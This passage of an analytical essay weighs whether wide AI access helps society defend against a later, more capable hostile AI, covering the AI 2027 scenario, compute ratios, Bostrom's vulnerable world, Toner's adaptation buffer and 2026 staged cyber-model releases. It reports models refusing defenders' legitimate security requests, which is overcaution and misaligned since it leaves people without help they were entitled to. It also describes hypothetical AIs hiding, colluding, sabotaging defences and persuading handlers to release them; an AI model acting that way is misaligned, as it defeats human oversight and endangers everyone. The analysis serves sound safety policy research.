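Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours.

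Buterin objects that in this scenario the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fill buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

Buterin estimates that better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make an eighteenfold cut. A person with measles typically infects twelve to eighteen others where nobody is immune, so a cut that large would stop an outbreak from growing. But Buterin puts the combined reduction at "perhaps 10-20x", and at the lower end of that range measles would still spread.

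He thinks a high chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he does not claim that people would win such a war cleanly. This again assumes that the AI can be deterred. His defences also require that local authorities run physical security without being puppets of the leading AI, that this AI be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and that it not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist. To meet the last condition, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and only slightly less intelligent than the system trying to persuade them.

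Buterin concludes that opposing open weights has become riskier, because defence is unrealistic when one party gets far ahead of the others. But he does not think that openness alone makes it good to advance the frontier.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Vitalik Buterin about open source and that a friendly AI and the company behind it could foil any particular attack if they prepared carefully. But he thought a six-month lag was probably too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, even while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, and if at least one of them had an AI it could trust. He expected that making an AI trustworthy would alone take a company more than three months. Tom Davidson, who also studies how quickly AI might take off, replied that six months seemed fine, because an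 AI trying to take over would need years to build factories and other physical infrastructure.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the pace of progress affects the defenders' advantage. Suppose defenders hold 20 times the attacker's compute, and the amount of useful work the best AI can do with a unit of compute doubles every four months. If the attacker has the best AI and the defenders use one that is *L* months older, their advantage is 20 ÷ 2^(*L*/4). The table compares this with a period in which the amount doubles every month.

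| Defenders' lag | Advantage if value doubles every four months | Advantage if value doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 3 months | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 10 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| 17 months | 1.05 | under 0.001 |

At the slower pace, a lag of four months halves the defenders' advantage and about 17 months erases it. Doubling their compute would give them only four more months. At the faster pace, which is closer to the period Kokotajlo had in mind, defenders who are three months behind still have 2.5 times the attacker's strength, but those who are six months behind have less than a third of it. Davidson's point about factories is a reason to doubt that the attacker could turn its lead into physical power as quickly as the table suggests. Researchers can measure how far open models trail the frontier, but a lag that is harmless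 in one year could be fatal in another.

### What a ratio of compute leaves out

Only compute used for defence counts towards a society's advantage over an attacker. A society with 1,000 times the attacker's compute has only a 20-fold advantage if it uses 98% of its machines for entertainment, advertising and other business. Barak therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and protection at all times.

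The calculation also assumes that many weak systems add up to a strong one. That may be true of searching a million programs for flaws but not of understanding a new kind of attack, just as a thousand people who can't follow a proof don't amount to one mathematician. Adding systems helps least when they all have the same weakness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models AI monitors in finance and finds that those with the same underlying model share a blind spot that more copies don't remove. Only monitors that observe the world in genuinely different ways can cover it.

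When an attacker captures machines, the defenders lose that compute and the attacker gains it. Suppose the defenders start with 20 units of compute and the attacker with one. If the attacker captures a tenth of the defenders' compute, the defenders have 18 units and the attacker has three, so the defenders' advantage falls from a factor of 20 to a factor of six.

An attacker that starts small may also grow. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, imagines an AI that hides, builds self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and keeps improving itself until it has an attack that will work. Suppose such an AI starts with a twentieth of the defenders' compute. If it doubles its compute every three months while they double theirs once a year, it catches up in about 17 months, even without better software. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold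 Takes, argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could win if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and acted together.

These points are consistent with the premise that danger depends on relative power, but they mean that relative power is hard to measure and easy to lose. There is also no theory yet of what ratio of power would be enough. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), which analyses attackers and defenders who seek advice from the same AI, leaves unequal computing power as a question for future research.

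### Why good AIs may fail to stop bad ones

Defenders may also be unable to use the strength they have. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful and well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop dangerous ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act. Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. He also considers drastic alternatives, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct, but thinks these are unlikely to happen.

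The law constrains defenders more than it constrains a hostile AI. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post they wrote partly with AI, point out that a hostile AI can spread to any server it manages to hack and hire helpers with stolen money. An AI that works for a private security company may have few legal options beyond its clients' own systems. A police AI can act only after someone breaks a law, and only within its own country, while an army's AI that acts abroad might start a war. But they also note that defenders can have lawful access to money, staff, communication channels and help from the authorities, and that the public may believe them. An AI in hiding lacks most of these advantages, at least at first.

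Distrust is harder to answer because it is often sensible. Suppose a hospital's AI detects an intruder at three in the morning and recommends cutting off part of the network. Waiting for a manager to wake up gives the intruder another half hour, but letting the AI act alone means trusting a system that may be mistaken or already compromised. Wide access could help, since thousands of hospitals would learn which decisions their AI makes well. But a good record against ordinary criminals is weak evidence of how the AI would behave once a more capable AI was trying to subvert it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

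The most capable AIs might also be working against people from the start. In the discussion of Buterin's essay under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski objected that in *AI 2027* all the most capable AIs belong to one coalition. People would have to ask those AIs for the filters and sensors, and the AIs could fail to invent them or supply poor ones. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the fifty most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list, since a great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be a reason to suspect sabotage. Kokotajlo thought people would differ too much about priorities to tell sabotage from ordinary disagreement, and Davidson doubted that a company would bother to make the comparison.

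Having several leading AIs might not reduce the danger. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter replied that one of them might do better by siding with people in return for most of the spoils. Thane Ruthenis answered that people couldn't enforce such a bargain, so the AI would abandon them once they were no longer useful.

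This is a strong reason to give many people access to independent AI systems, because they can check a suspicious AI's advice only if they have another AI to ask. The case is weaker for giving them copies of the same few models. Demski noted that even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

### When one success is enough

Barak's argument works best against an attacker that has to keep winning, but Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a case where attackers don't have to. In its hypothetical example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't keep such a simple method secret for long, and they couldn't confiscate all the glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would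 destroy many cities, even though almost everyone else wanted to stop them.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

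Barak rejects Bostrom's argument. He argues that as long as aligned superintelligences dominate unaligned ones, the aligned ones will discover any dangerous technology first, which leaves time to prepare. Bostrom also assumes that governments can do little to prevent harm, and Barak replies that they mobilised quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and enforced harsh restrictions on their citizens.

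Neither answer fully addresses this case. Discovering the glass-and-metal bomb first helps only if a protection can be built, and Bostrom allows that there may be none. Pandemic restrictions could do a lot of good without stopping every infected person, but every bomber the police miss destroys a city. As an invented example, if one person in 100 million would build such a bomb, there would be about 80 such people worldwide. The police would outnumber them many thousands of times over, but this would hardly matter, because even if the police stopped 95% of them, four would still succeed.

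Barak's point that larger attacks take more resources still has some merit. The loss of four cities would be horrific, but it would kill far less than 15% of the world's population and fall even further short of extinction. So the premise that harm depends on relative power is more likely to hold for takeover and extinction than for mass murder. A system trying to replace the world's governments has to defeat whatever they can use against it, while killing a great many people may only require getting past their defenses once.

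The remedies differ too. Bostrom thinks that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require far more preventive policing and global governance. Buterin worries that a powerful AI could subvert such a top-down system and use it for attack, so he would put more effort into making targets hard to hurt, which he calls "armor the sheep". Kokotajlo replied that police hunt murderers because it isn't feasible to keep everyone in body armour. He would choose between these approaches case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

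### Defences that still work against a stronger attacker

Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, with no distinct moment when AGI arrives. If someone instead found a way to make each unit of compute 20 times as valuable and kept it secret, the defenders would immediately lose their 20-to-one advantage.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is both more likely and more dangerous than a slow one. They argue that anyone who could control the first AI to emerge from a sudden takeoff well enough to choose its goals should use that control to spread the technology among many parties that check each other. But the people in control might not want to share it, and in the more worrying cases nobody controls the AI.

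The paper is more helpful on which protections would last. An AGI could carry out every kind of cyberattack that people can, and others too. A world that is safe against AGI would therefore also be safe against human hackers, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. Even a firm that has stopped every criminal so far may not have faced a skilled one.

Some protections do carry over, because they don't depend on the attacker's intelligence. Peterson and colleagues give the example of seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. It has a mathematical proof of its security, and it withstood an attack by expert testers. If the proof is right and its assumptions hold, a superintelligence couldn't break the rules it covers, just as it couldn't find the largest prime number. They conclude that people could secure such systems well before AGI arrives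 and that the systems would stay secure afterwards.

A proof about software holds only if the chip does what its design says, and a manufacturer may have built in a trap door. Peterson and colleagues propose running an open processor design on reprogrammable chips, laid out randomly on each one, so that nobody could plant a flaw that worked on most of them without leaving visible traces. The processor would run at least ten times slower than ordinary chips, and they expect hardly anyone to adopt it.

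An attacker can also work by persuading people. Bostrom suggested that an AI on a sealed computer might talk its handlers into releasing it, but the authors thought it implausible that people would be so gullible. Their paper cites nothing later than 2017, and that judgement looks weaker now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

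The same reasoning applies outside software. An air filter catches particles of a given size no matter who designed the virus inside them, and a water company's offline backups survive any attack that needs a network. A stronger attacker has to find another way in, and may succeed. Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones. Fraud detectors and other systems that look for suspicious behaviour protect less well against a more capable attacker, which can do something new or behave perfectly until the last moment.

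Barak nevertheless thinks detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who said that burglars stay out of a house because of its alarm, not its lock. An attacker has to get past an AI's refusals only once, but if someone is watching for dangerous requests, the attacker has to avoid notice every time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reaches a different conclusion about irreversible financial disasters. In its model, AI that detects and responds to trouble helps with recoverable losses, but only prevention reduces the risk of irreversible ones. An alarm protects a house if the police can get there in time, so Barak's advice is good against people who need weeks to prepare an attack, but a system that needs only minutes would leave little time to respond.

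Defences that would still work against a more powerful system are also useful before it arrives. Barak and Edelman note that better preventive measures work against today's human attackers as well as hypothetical AI ones, so a hospital that installs them benefits even if no hostile superintelligence ever appears. Yet according to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the techniques for secure computing since the 1960s and 1970s, and an extra cost of 3% is enough to make wide adoption very unlikely. They expect that after a major breach most organisations would put even more effort into familiar methods that don't work, because nobody wants to try something that looks experimental in an emergency.

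## How access turns into defences, and who needs it

A useful tool doesn't become a defence just because people have access to it, as the long neglect of secure computing shows. The case for wide access holds only if people who get the earlier AI have defences running by the time the later system arrives.

Access could get them there most directly through tools, as when a software company uses an AI to find flaws in its own product, or a water company buys an alarm system that uses AI. People also gain practical skill. A hospital technician who has worked with an AI every day for two years knows roughly when its advice is sound and when it is made up, and a training course is a poor substitute for that experience. Insurers, courts, regulators and schools learn more slowly, because they find out what AI can do largely from what goes wrong and then need time to change their rules.

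A fairly small number of companies and volunteers could build most of the tools, so tools alone don't require wide access. Skill does, because people gain it only by using the AI. Institutions require wider access than tools but less than skill. A laboratory can test whether a model writes a convincing fraudulent email, but nobody learns which frauds people will attempt, or fall for, until many people have the model.

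### Where defences can break the chain of harm

To sort possible defences, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and who has them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and limiting who can use it don't count, because they change the AI or its spread. The researchers compare this to climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from adjusting to a warmer world.

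"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a chain of five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three steps. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use more difficult or costly, *defence* makes that use less likely to cause the first harm, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards.

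Their running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. He might send them to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The first harm occurs if he gets into the company's secret files. The wider damage occurs if he sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

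For avoidance, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. For defence, it can train staff to spot such emails, install software that flags suspicious ones, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. For remedy, it can keep some false and misleading documents on its servers. The government can also discourage the company's engineers from working for the foreign state, since stolen documents are often of little use without unwritten know-how.

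Hardly any of this requires the company, let alone the public, to have an AI model. The same goes for many of the paper's other suggestions, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. That counts against the premise as its supporters usually put it, because much of what protects a society has little to do with who can use AI. Access matters more for knowing what to prepare for. A company is unlikely to train its staff against emails it doesn't believe a machine can write.

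Bernardi and colleagues describe preparation as a cycle in which a society identifies risks, chooses responses, then puts them in place and measures how well they work. They call its capacity to keep doing this *resilience*. Some of the information needed to identify risks is available before a model's release, from records of large training runs and tests for dangerous abilities. The rest comes from seeing how people use the model and what goes wrong, so access to a model helps most in gathering this information.

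The last step is often the slowest. People understood the harm from smoking for decades before societies did much about it, and a cigarette's effects are far easier to trace than an AI's. In Britain, pedestrian deaths fell partly because people became more careful, but speed limits and road safety campaigns also helped. Familiarity with AI probably won't be enough on its own either.

The framework also covers a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because AI seems more efficient, until nobody can check its work. For avoidance, the paper suggests keeping AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has passed something like the trials for a new medicine. Defence could mean requiring human approval for some decisions. As a remedy, public agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, provided the agencies still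 have the power to do so. If a hostile system had already overpowered society, nobody would be left to apply a remedy, so protection against the later system depends entirely on avoidance and defence.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

How much defenders can do depends on how much time they have. In April 2025 Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a dangerous capability gets cheaper so quickly that keeping it out of most hands indefinitely would take ever more intrusive policing. But there is first a period, which she calls the adaptation buffer, when only a few companies have the capability and everyone else can see what attackers will soon be able to do.

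She suggests using it to warn the operators of power grids and water systems, build new AI abilities into widely used security products, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She says that she isn't an expert in computer security or biosecurity and that these are only sketches. Many of these measures don't involve AI, and she thinks people who ask whether good AI can beat bad AI are looking at only a small part of the problem.

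One of two ways to lengthen a buffer is to delay its end with limited restrictions, so that openly available models arrive later. Even companies that publish weights sometimes do this. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

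The other way is to forecast which dangerous abilities are coming and start preparing earlier. For example, companies now run trials to measure how much a model helps a novice with the steps of making a biological weapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

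Helen Toner doesn't promise that the buffers will be long enough. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without warning. In an interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, she said attackers are likely to move first. A teenager in a basement can try a new model the day it comes out, while thousands of infrastructure operators have to work through very old code on networks where office computers and machinery follow different update rules. She expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers. Operators need well-designed tools that are ready to install much more than they need the most advanced model.

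Toner also limits her argument to misuse. She is "much less sanguine" about loss of control, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her method lets defenders use a frontier model to prepare for attackers who will have the same ability next year. But if the most advanced system is itself the attacker, defenders have no earlier copy of it to learn from. So a buffer mainly lowers the chance of catastrophe in the years before the later system arrives. It helps against that system only if the same protections still work, as an air filter or a proven piece of software might.

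### How long the buffers are

A buffer ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model with the same ability comes out. Epoch AI, a research organisation tracking AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, based on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

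The newest estimate is by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, as summarised in Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. For each open model, he measured the time from the public release of the first closed model that had scored as well to the release of the open model's weights. Most of the lags up to December 2026 were between two and six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, matched a model that Anthropic had released only 64 days earlier.

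The best public measurements for hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

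These figures apply only to hacking, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The testers also did little to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, likewise matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February 2026, though it matched its overall ability to that of one from December 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open model for hacking in October, was six to seven months behind. It is too early to say that the buffer for hacking is steadily shrinking.

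Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the open models' lag by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private tests may exaggerate the lag, because outside companies sometimes run the open models badly.

Having a model's weights doesn't always mean being able to run it. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialised chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one chip was 23 points below the top score on Mozilla's chart. The hardware requirement might hold back a lone teenager for some months longer, but a criminal group can rent the machines. The requirement also holds back a small hospital that wants to run its own model. The delay may not last, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small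 enough for consumer hardware caught up with the frontier within a year.

A long gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones gives defenders with access to the closed models more time to prepare for misuse. But anyone who depends on open weights has to face the later system with older tools, and Kokotajlo thought that even six months behind was probably too far.

### Getting AI is faster than building with it

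People have taken up AI very quickly. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak puts ChatGPT's users at nearly a billion, less than four years after its launch. A Mozilla report found that 73% of large companies had adopted closed AI and 57% had adopted open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. These percentages don't measure how many companies use AI for security, since a company may count as an adopter because its sales staff write emails with it.

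Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Mozilla found that the cost of performance similar to GPT-4's, a leading model of 2023, had fallen fiftyfold in three years. The work of operating a model is what slows companies down. A company that runs its own model has to maintain and secure the machines, install updates and satisfy regulators.

Companies that already use AI can change models quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence report cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who may be able to switch by editing one line of code. A power company that has to replace old control equipment at fifty substations can't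 move that quickly, however good its AI is.

### Giving some defenders a head start

Suppose any organisation needs 18 months to build its defences after it first gets an AI, and the later system arrives in month 24. Attackers get the AI when the general public does. A government or company can release the AI to everyone in month 0, or give chosen defenders a head start.

| Head start | Chosen defenders ready | Everyone else ready | Months of exposure to misuse, chosen defenders | Months of exposure to misuse, everyone else |
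|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | Month 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Month 24 | 12 | 18 |
| 12 months | Month 18 | Month 30 | 6 | 18 |

With wide access from the start, everyone is ready in month 18, six months before the later system arrives, but attackers have also had the AI for those 18 months. A 12-month head start makes the work much easier for the chosen defenders, but everyone else isn't ready until month 30, six months after the later system arrives.

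Everyone else gains nothing from the head start in this example. They are exposed to misuse for 18 months in every case, because attackers always start at the same time as they do. Waiting only moves those months closer to the arrival of the later system.

The work takes 18 months and 24 are available, so chosen defenders can get access up to six months before everyone else, and everyone will still be ready in time. Someone who wants to hold a model back for a year has to believe either that the later system is at least 30 months away or that most people don't need their own access to be safe.

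Nobody knows when the later system will arrive. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time between months 12 and 36, everyone else would have a 25% chance of being unprepared if nobody had a head start. Each month of head start would add about four percentage points, so a six-month head start would raise the chance to 50% and a 12-month one to 75%.

A 12-month restriction might not last 12 months. If an open model with the same ability appears after six, attackers and everyone else can use that instead. On the 2026 figures, a company that restricts its best hacking model controls who has that ability for perhaps half a year, which gives defenders about a third of the time they need in the example.

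### When one fix protects many customers

A supplier can often build defences for hospitals, banks and households, but the table is also based on the assumption that each has to build its own. Suppose a software company gets the AI in month 0 and has its fixes ready in month 18, and its customers take two months to install them. The customers are then protected in month 20, four months before the later system arrives, even if they never use the AI themselves.

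In this version, the customers are exposed for 20 months if attackers get the AI in month 0, but for only eight if the supplier has a 12-month head start. Staged access is therefore better for everybody, including the people who had to wait.

With many important defences, one supplier can protect many people. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA protects people who have never heard of it, and an email provider can filter fraudulent messages for millions of customers at once. For such defences, preparedness is a reason to give the right suppliers early access to AI, but not a reason to give it to everybody.

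But customers have to install what the supplier sends them. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. AI may make the delay between publishing a fix and installing it more dangerous, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

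Suppliers can't fix every weakness. A hospital may depend on a program that a former employee wrote fifteen years ago, or on a scanner whose maker has gone out of business. It may have bought good software and set it up badly. Only the hospital can rehearse its switch to paper records. Barak points out that hospitals and city halls often can't afford a security team to install updates, check settings and watch the network, and he expects AI agents to do that work around the clock. The hospital needs its own access to a dependable AI product for this, though not necessarily to a frontier model.

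So the need for defences supports giving early access to suppliers and the largest operators, followed fairly soon by wide access for everyone who has to install and configure defences and practise using them. It doesn't require a company to publish a new model's weights on the first day. The main risk of staged access is that the people deciding who gets the AI early will leave out someone who turns out to need it badly.

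### The staged releases of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that others would soon have similar abilities. The company set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access.

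This is close to the supplier model, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, it fixes it for an enormous number of people. The list of launch partners includes no hospital, water company or local authority.

About six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The number fixed is bound to be smaller. Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws. Adding thousands more people to look for flaws might have helped very little at that stage, and could have made the queue longer, because the maintainers needed help with checking and repairing.

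In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each would have to meet the company's security requirements. The condition is sensible, because a partner with poor security could let the model leak to attackers, but it also tends to exclude the organisations with the weakest defences, which most need help.

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has more levels. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 10 August 2026) announced two tiers for approved users. Daybreak Blue provides general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them.

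OpenAI also lets security companies build its models into their own products, so that customers benefit through services they already use, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists Cloudflare and Cisco among the companies that can do this. This arrangement comes closest to what Toner wanted for infrastructure operators, though they may never know which model protects them.

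The new tiers were partly a response to the ordinary models refusing defenders' requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. Investigating an attack involves asking many of the same questions as carrying one out, so a model that refuses to help attackers may also refuse to help investigators.

Axios adds that OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, only days earlier because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and its launch announcement said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The chosen organisations therefore had a head start of only days for most purposes, but OpenAI set no date for general access to the model's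 most dangerous abilities.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. When Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, their safeguards made them refuse, @IT reports. It turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides of the argument that followed. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thought this was overstated. He said the industry shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

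The incident is good evidence that a list of approved defenders will have gaps, and that an emergency is a bad time to apply to join it. It is weaker evidence for open weights in general. Hugging Face has staff who can set up a large model in the middle of an attack, and most victims don't. A provider could also have met the same need by approving companies like Hugging Face in advance, or by keeping an emergency line for organisations under attack. Until such arrangements exist and work, an open model is useful for a defender to have in reserve.

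### Barak's case against the chosen few

In his essay on how the arrival of very capable AI could go badly wrong, Barak treats restricted access as a danger in itself. He again writes only for himself, though his employer, OpenAI, earns its money from wide access. He thinks measures against one danger often make another worse, and that keeping AI in a few hands to prevent misuse could help a small group take power.

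A government that wants to persecute its opponents now needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some of them will leak documents, complain or resign. AI systems that do the same work may do none of those things. Barak also thinks the American executive is adopting AI faster than Congress and the courts, which are supposed to restrain it. He therefore wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too. An AI can read large collections of documents that no journalist would have time to read.

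Barak doesn't want to rely on the AI to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. He argues that a model working inside a classified project would know too little about the outside world to recognise one, and he doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak secrets. If he's right, people outside the government need the means to watch it, and no software supplier can provide that kind of preparedness.

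Barak also describes how restriction might lead to war. In his scenario, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but far from catastrophic, and the American government panics and stops the general release of new models. Only the laboratories and the national security agencies then have access to the best AI. Rumours spread about what it can do, China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a brief advantage and strikes first. Barak offers this as a rough outline of one possible disaster and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

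Barak argues that laboratories and national security agencies would put such powerful models to the riskiest uses of all. He therefore disagrees with people who would limit the models to these institutions because safety techniques aren't good enough for public use. If developers trust a model to help defend the country or train its successor, they should also be able to make it safe enough to share. Failures may also go unnoticed in a closed setting, whereas millions of users would soon spot them.

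He thinks monitoring can make wide release safe enough, because it deters people as a burglar alarm does. A North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the only risk were a refusal, but would think harder if the attempt could expose his whole plan.

Barak concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, and that restrictions on questions about biological weapons can buy time. He objects mainly to broad restrictions based on hypothetical risks, and would accept narrow ones aimed at measurable risks. His position is fairly close to that of Toner, who favours delaying dangerous capabilities for a while and found that many advocates of nonproliferation privately want little more than that.

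Barak's argument about national security also works in reverse, since someone who doubts that a model is safe enough for the public may conclude that it isn't safe enough to train its successor either. He admits that a public service and a laboratory also fail in different ways. If one in ten million users of a service has both the skill and the wish to cause a disaster, a service with a billion users has a hundred of them, and a laboratory with a thousand vetted employees probably has none.

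Monitoring works only while the developer runs the model. The North Korean officer could download an open-weight model and ask it anything he liked. Barak's reasoning therefore supports a monitored public service much better than it supports publishing the weights of the most capable models.

The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. If a new frontier model appears every four months and each goes to the chosen users six months early, everyone else is always at least one model behind. This may not matter much while AI improves slowly. But if it improves as fast as many people expect once AI does most of the research, a six-month lead could be enough for the chosen users to rule over everyone else.

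Developers could reduce the danger by giving courts, legislatures, auditors and news organisations early access alongside the software companies, since their work is a defence too. But somebody would still have to approve them, and if the government did this, it would decide which of its critics could use the best tools for watching it.

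## Whether attack or defence gains more from the same AI

Attackers eventually get much the same AI as defenders, no matter how a company or government staggers access. The third premise is that defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do. Computer security is the best field for testing this, because both sides already use AI and researchers have measured some of the results.

### What the balance measures

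The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it for wars over territory as the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is three to one. A higher ratio is better for the defender.

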